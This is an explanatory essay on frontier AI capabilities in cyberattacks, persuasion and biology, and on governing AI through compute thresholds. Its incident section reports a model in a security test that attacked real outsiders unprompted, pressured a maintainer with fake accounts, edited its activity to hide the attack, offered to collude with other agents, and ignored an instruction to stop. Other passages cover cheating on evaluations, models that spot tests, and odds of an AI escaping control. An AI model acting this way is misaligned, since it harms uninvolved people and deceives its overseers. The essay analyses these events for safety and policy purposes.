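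AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, as a step up from earlier ones. AISI reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

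AISI compares models with people by estimating how long each short task would take a human expert, then working out the longest tasks the models can handle. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, and ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that its tests are now too short to show where the models would start to fail.

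Real targets can be much harder to attack than the simulated networks. The simulated attacks start with the attacker already inside a small network, and AISI notes that nobody defends it and that the attacker isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so some successes may have used flaws in the test that a real company's network wouldn't have. The results are good evidence that a model can take over a weakly defended network, but they don't show that it could beat a competent security team.

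Hacking suits a data-hungry learner for most of the reasons that games do. The target is software, so a developer can copy it, attack thousands of copies at once and reset them afterwards. A program can check whether each attack worked. Models also start with the programming skill they gained from code and verifiers. Developers publish little about how much hacking practice they add, but nobody thinks these models learned as efficiently as a person. So step 2 is false for attacks on weak networks.

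The effect on the outside world is harder to judge, because defenders can use the same skill. AISI, for example, has used frontier models to check its research platform for misconfigurations. Counting the flaws that people find wouldn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more. If AI doubled the number of known flaws and attackers kept exploiting 1% of them, the number of exploited flaws would also double. Neither the share nor the number of exploited flaws would measure damage, since one flaw in a widely used program can matter more than a hundred in obscure ones.

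### Persuasion

AI is better than human experts at persuading people in text conversations, even though persuasion looks like a harder skill to practise in bulk, because nobody can reset a person and try a different argument. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

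| Human persuaders | Their preparation | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 conversations each over their careers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research, on issues they chose | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
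| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool built around the AI that beat them | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AIs were ordinary commercial models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with instructions to persuade people by giving them information. This counts against a strict version of the deficit view, because whatever the models learned in general training carried over well enough to beat specialists. (Developers also train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, which may have rewarded convincing ones.)

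Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims, so the AI seems to have won by supplying more material.

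It also did better than humans when money was at stake. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

These effects mostly wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after 5 to 10 months and found that the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When people got another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

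Even two points could matter in a very close election, if a campaign could get enough voters to talk to its chatbot and the other side didn't have one too. Fraud looks like the more immediate danger. The persuasive effect fades, but that hardly matters to a swindler, who needs the victim to believe a story only until the money is gone.

### Biology

The main worry in biology is that AI could help someone without expert training make a biological weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help of this kind. That was a sensible precaution, but inconclusive tests are much weaker evidence of a dangerous ability than AISI's record of models completing attacks on simulated networks.

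AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, over two years of tests in fields important to national security and public safety, AI improved in every field and was rapidly passing expert baselines. A beginner using an AI that scores at expert level on written questions would still have to do all the physical work. Even with good advice, the beginner may lack the equipment or manual skill, or fail to notice that an experiment has gone wrong. The most informative test would give some beginners an AI and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups did at harmless laboratory tasks.

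A language model's knowledge of biology comes largely from what scientists have written. Giving it practice is harder, because real experiments take days or weeks and a computer can't check most of them. Specialised models depend on data too. In October 2026, AISI reported on open protein models whose developers had filtered the training data as a safeguard. The filtering worked and was selective, but further training could undo it. On the deficit view, a model will lack a skill if it wasn't trained on the relevant data, but that offers little protection if someone else can supply the data later.

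### An attack that nobody requested

In July 2026 a model used both hacking and persuasion against people nobody had told it to attack. AISI had asked AI agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It ran the test 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of those 10 runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times in all, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

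In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same test, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it thought harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. The unauthorized activity had begun three days before AISI noticed it.

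The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a setup mistake also led the agent to conclude the task couldn't be solved within the rules. But Mythos 5 behaved this way in other runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

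To test whether the model thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the attack with a simulated internet. They edited the model's notes on its work so far to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone real, but it kept attacking in every run they observed. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

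Mythos 5 often had poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning because the bad arguments always favoured continuing the attack.

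They also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or fewer. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Later Claude models attacked very rarely, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested, so they may have become better behaved or just better at spotting tests.

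Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they didn't examine the training itself. If they are right, poor generalization made the model more dangerous in this incident, because its technical skill carried over to real websites without its restraint. People who hold the deficit view usually treat poor generalization as a limit on what AI can do.

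Anthropic found four similar incidents in which Claude models reached real systems because a testing partner had mistakenly connected them to the internet. The partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also cites incidents involving OpenAI and Meta. All these incidents happened during hacking tests, so they don't show how often models would act this way in ordinary use.

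### Skills with few chances to practise

Running an organisation, winning political power and fighting a war provide fewer results to learn from than hacking does, and the results arrive more slowly. A politician who stands for office every four years will contest ten elections in a 40-year career. A general may fight in one or two major wars, against enemies who have studied the last one. A company that reorganises may wait two years to see whether profits improve, and even then it can't rerun those years without the reorganisation to find out what caused the change. Simulations help less than they do for hacking, since someone has to decide in advance how the simulated voters or soldiers will react. A learner that needs thousands of examples is therefore at a disadvantage unless much of what it learns from history and easier tasks carries over. But scarce feedback also limits people. Human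 politicians have never had the equivalent of a chess master's thousands of games, so the standard an AI would have to beat may be lower than it was in chess.

### Whether one dangerous skill is enough

An AI that is poor at all of this could still be dangerous if one skill were enough, and Kokotajlo thinks persuasion might be that skill. Whether he is right depends on the kind of danger and on who supplies the skills the AI lacks.

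When people misuse an AI, they supply the other things an attack needs. A criminal gang already has a motive, a way to launder money and some idea of whom to attack, and may lack only a skilled hacker. An AI that can break into weakly defended networks can do the hacker's job. That one skill is clearly enough here, although the harm would be large only if important targets were also weakly defended or the gang could attack very many targets at once. A gifted human hacker would give the gang much the same ability, but the gang could run 10,000 copies of an AI.

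An AI trying to keep control against people's wishes would have to manage several things together. Suppose it had a 95% chance of breaking into the computers it needed, an 80% chance of talking employees into helping, a 20% chance of staying hidden for a year and a 5% chance of keeping its hardware running. If these chances were independent, it would succeed with probability

0.95 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.05 ≈ 0.8%

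These invented numbers illustrate why improving a strong skill does little when another is weak. Perfect hacking would leave the total at about 0.8%, but the total would rise to 76% if human accomplices could reliably hide the AI and maintain its hardware.

The best argument that one skill is enough is that an AI might use it to get the others. A very good hacker could steal money and pay people to do what it couldn't, and a very good persuader could recruit them without paying. AI research would be the most powerful of these skills if it led to the efficient successor that Forethought expects. The argument is plausible, but each of these routes requires some judgement about whom to trust and when to stop, which an AI has few chances to practise.

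Mythos 5 tried this kind of exchange when it used fake accounts to get its code accepted, but failed because the maintainer was suspicious. The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had agreed to a conversation about politics and had little reason to think the other side meant them harm. Changing these participants' minds more effectively than a debating champion may be weak evidence that an AI can fool a programmer who is checking code for tricks. One failure is also weak evidence that it can't, since the model could have tried the same thing on many projects and needed only one careless maintainer. But to stay in control afterwards, it would have had to keep fooling people who now knew what to look for.

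## Whether the need for data and compute makes dangerous AI easier to govern

People can guard against a dangerous AI only if they know it exists. Slow learning may help here, because an AI that needs trillions of examples also needs a lot of equipment, which is hard to hide. Some researchers who work on AI policy think this gives governments an opening. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Training the most capable AI takes an enormous number of operations, partly because it learns from so much data.
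2. Doing that many operations in a few months takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, a large building, a lot of electricity and hundreds of millions of dollars.
3. Few organisations can afford this, and outsiders can find out which ones have the equipment.
4. Governments can therefore set conditions on those organisations before anyone builds something dangerous.

If the argument is right, the expense that the cost view describes gives some protection, as long as the expense lasts and nobody can get a dangerous AI without paying it.

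### Why chips are easier to control than data

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, which AI developers also need. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published method, and nobody can take the copies back. But two developers can't use the same chip at the same time, and whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Chips are also easy to count, and very few companies can make them. When the paper came out, TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML builds.

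The paper's assumptions show how large a training run of 10^26 operations would be. An Nvidia H100 chip does at most 990 trillion operations a second, developers get about 30% of that in practice, and a chip rents for $5.60 an hour. The run would need

10^26 / (990 × 10^12 × 0.3 × 3,600) ≈ 94 million chip-hours

or 39,000 chips for 100 days, at a cost of about $520 million. (The paper says "no less than $100 million", but its footnote works out the price for GPT-4, which took a fifth as many operations.) The machines would draw about 50 megawatts, before cooling.

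A large AI data centre is hard to hide, though Sastry and colleagues note that someone could put one underground or inside another industrial site. Finding it also doesn't reveal what its owner is training, so governments would need the owner to report that. Rules for these data centres would leave nearly everyone else unaffected, since only about 1 in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022 were high-end AI chips for data centres.

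The argument works less well for AI that is dangerous in only one narrow field, which may need less compute. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting how proteins fold, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, tried to address this by setting a lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences (10^23 operations) than for other models (10^26).

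### Laws with a compute threshold

Three current laws use training compute to pick out the models that need extra attention:

| Law | Threshold in operations | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties began in August 2025 | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
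| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |

The EU threshold only creates a presumption that a model is unusually risky. A developer can argue that a model above it isn't, and the European Commission can add models below it. New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

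### How quickly a threshold ages

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho et al., in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put the improvement at about sixfold a year. After t years, matching a model that originally took 10^26 operations would take

10^26 / 6^t

With the same assumptions about chips as before, the run shrinks like this:

| Years later | Operations | Chips for 100 days | Power | Rent at 2024 prices |
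|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 39,000 | 50 megawatts | $520 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6,500 | 8 megawatts | $87 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1,080 | 1.4 megawatts | $15 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 180 | 0.2 megawatts | $2.4 million |

The compute needed to train the model would fall below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. After three years, many start-ups could afford the training run, and satellites would not be able to identify it.

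The rate may be much lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that the core learning methods have become less than ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. This estimate excludes the Transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training text. At 30% a year, matching the model would still take 4.6 × 10^25 operations after three years, about 100 times as many as in the table.

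Byrnes thinks some higher estimates come from treating a single improvement as a steady trend. Suppose the Transformer's advantage over older designs is ten times greater in today's large models than in the small ones of 2018. A study could then record a tenfold gain in efficiency, even though developers had only made their Transformers bigger. Like Patel, he credits much of the real improvement to better data, which mainly helps the companies that own it.

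But the total cost of a given ability can fall quickly even if Byrnes is right. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and a program called nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving might break down as

6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8 = 600

for cheaper hardware, better learning methods, better engineering and better data. Cheaper hardware doesn't change the number of operations, so a threshold counted in operations misses it entirely. (The efficient learner that Byrnes expects would slip under all these thresholds, since he thinks it would need very little compute.)

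Models near the frontier already fall below the American compute thresholds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reports that he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one training run (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Since June, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25.

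According to Willison's blog (2025), Anthropic also said in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with fewer than 10^26 floating-point operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic expected future models to be much bigger.

The disclosure worried people who want an international agreement to slow AI down. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points to a proposal called Plan A, which would let researchers publish better algorithms because inspectors would watch every cluster of chips large enough to use them. If a few thousand chips are enough to use these algorithms, inspectors will miss some of the clusters.

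Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more. In Nesov's hypothetical case, Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and this year's methods are three times as efficient, so a rival would still need 10^26 to match it. That is a fair point about today, but with efficiency improving sixfold a year, it will hold for only a few more months.

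### Compute that a training count misses

Developers can also spend compute on stages of training that a threshold may not cover. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training, on a smaller model (Epoch AI, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, 2025). But California's law counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as well as pre-training, so developers can't evade it by moving compute from one stage to another.

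Compute used while a model is running is harder to govern than compute used to train it. In the board game Hex, Jones found that a program with a tenth of the training compute could play equally well if it used about 15 times as much compute per move. If a similar tradeoff held for language models, a developer could stay well under a training compute threshold and make up the difference by using more compute per answer. That would be too expensive for a chatbot with a billion users, but a criminal with one important target might be willing to pay for it.

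The count also leaves out compute used for experiments. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it to test ideas and generate data. A company could do 100 runs of 9 × 10^25 operations each, for a total of 9 × 10^27, without any run crossing the American threshold. A law that counted all the compute a developer uses for research would cover this company. Better algorithms would also weaken such a law less, because companies tend to use the compute they save for more research.

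### Copying the result

Someone who copies a finished model avoids most of the training cost. One way is to distil it from its answers. Under the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training a model with 30 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes

6 × (30 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^23 operations

or about 1/550 of the American threshold. The copy would probably be weaker than the original, but it would benefit from compute that someone else paid for and that no count of its own training would include.

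On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official called it the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several.

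If the official is right, chip controls protect America's lead less than they appear to, since a company that can't buy enough chips to train a leading model can still buy answers from one. But the agencies have an interest in blaming distillation and the Chinese developers in playing it down, so the size of the effect is hard to judge from outside.

A developer can also publish a model's weights, or someone can steal them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a single hard drive. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a frontier model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, far too few to find by looking for large data centres. They also cite researchers who used one chip and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public.

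Sastry and colleagues compare AI training with uranium enrichment, which inspectors have monitored for decades. Enrichment is slow and expensive, and a country with a bomb design still needs enriched uranium. But a model's weights are the finished product of training, so someone who steals them can skip that expensive step.

Controlling chips is better suited to limiting broadly competent, dangerous AI at large scale than to preventing narrow misuse, because narrow misuse requires far fewer copies. A gang that wants to break into a few companies needs only a few dozen chips. Running millions of copies, whether to do AI research or to take over much of the economy, would still require very large data centres, even if the weights were free.

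### Limits on ability instead of compute

OpenAI has proposed measuring something closer to ability. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pre-training losses and suggested using them to compare developers. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) expresses loss as *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. If a model always gave the correct next token a probability of 50%, its loss would be −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 and its perplexity would be 2.

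Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when OpenAI's measure reaches 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that developers agree on common limits and cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up.

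Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss doesn't become outdated when algorithms improve. A model that uses a new method to reach the same loss with a sixth of the compute still hits the limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who calls perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason, but isn't sure it is the right measure.

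Companies would have to measure loss in the same way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 300, but one splits the page into 400 tokens and the other into 600. Their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.50, so the second looks much better. Measuring loss per character would remove this problem.

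Kaplan has more serious objections. Pre-training loss takes no account of what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives figures for four older OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
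| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Developers could also deliberately make their loss look worse, for example by changing how they finish pre-training. This would cost them almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. Making a finished model look worse on capability tests is riskier, since the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie to auditors.

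Kaplan also worries that the limit would push companies towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to misbehave. In an automated audit where lower scores indicate better behaviour, Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and its large Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better than it would outside a test.

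Kaplan's objections are convincing against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki wanted "other measurements" too. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much they speed up AI research. They seem to agree more than they disagree, though both work for companies that would be subject to the limits.

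### Who gains when learning gets cheaper

If sample efficiency is what keeps dangerous AI expensive, improving it might put that AI in more hands. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, find that this is only partly right. Let f(d) be the performance that a developer gets from d examples. A more efficient method gives

f(a × d), where a is greater than 1

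If AI systems become ten times as data-efficient, a newcomer with 1,000 examples can match what a large company used to do with 10,000. Tucker and colleagues call this the access effect. But the company also moves further ahead, because it can now do with its 10,000 examples what used to take 100,000. They call this the performance effect.

The company may even gain more, because it usually has more customers and products that can benefit from the improvement. Small improvements can also be very valuable. For example, raising a system's success rate from 99% to 99.9% increases the average number of tasks it completes before its first mistake from 99 to 999.

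This suggests that a sudden gain in efficiency would create two problems. Many more people could get abilities that only the leading developers have now, such as hacking weakly defended networks, and the leading developers would get abilities that nobody has seen before. Rules for the largest developers would address only the second problem.

Tucker and colleagues point out that wider access gives defenders the same tools as attackers, so whether harm increases depends partly on who adopts them faster. Deepfakes show the risk of wider access. They would be much less of a problem if each one took thousands of hours of video, but by 2020 one system could make them from as few as 32 frames.

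An AI's need for data also makes it less safe in some ways. Human feedback is one of the most expensive kinds of data, so a system that learned from less of it would be easier to supervise and correct. On the other hand, a large dataset is more likely to contain rare situations. Tucker and colleagues warn that if developers can get good results from small datasets, they may release systems that haven't been tested on unusual cases.

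### Whether the expense buys enough time

Sastry and colleagues accept that better algorithms and cheaper chips will gradually weaken controls on compute, and they recommend reviewing the thresholds at least once a year. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, each review would have to divide the threshold by six to keep covering that ability. By the third year, the threshold would apply to runs on 180 chips, and regulators would be dealing with thousands of harmless projects. Regulators could instead keep the threshold near the frontier, but they would then give up control over older abilities, including any that are already dangerous.

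Their better reply is that as long as more compute keeps producing better models, the most capable ones will be expensive to build and will come from a few rich developers. Kaplan's disclosure weakens this claim for single training runs but not for whole companies, which still need vast amounts of compute for research. Governments can therefore still find the organisations most likely to build something new and dangerous, even if the law's definition of a frontier model misses some of their products.

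Expense also delays everyone else. A developer with 1/100 of the leader's compute would match the leader's present model after

ln 100 / ln 6 ≈ 2.6 years

at sixfold a year, or after about 17.5 years at Byrnes's 30%. Copying makes the real delay much shorter. The Epoch AI report that Patel cites puts open models only about four months behind the best closed ones. For hacking, four months might be long enough to find and repair the worst flaws in important software, if defenders got the best model first and worked quickly. It is not long enough to replace old equipment in hospitals and power stations.

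This information helps only if someone uses it. The American laws mostly require companies to publish plans and report incidents, and a report that arrives 15 days after an incident may come too late to stop it. Regulators who watch only released products would also miss the most capable models. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had an unreleased model in November that scored 186.3 on an ability index, while its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4.

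Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outside evaluators test such models inside the companies. Anthropic has also postponed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Both steps are voluntary. If an evaluator found that an unreleased model could run a serious cyberattack, stopping work on it would still require a willing company or a government with the power to order a halt.
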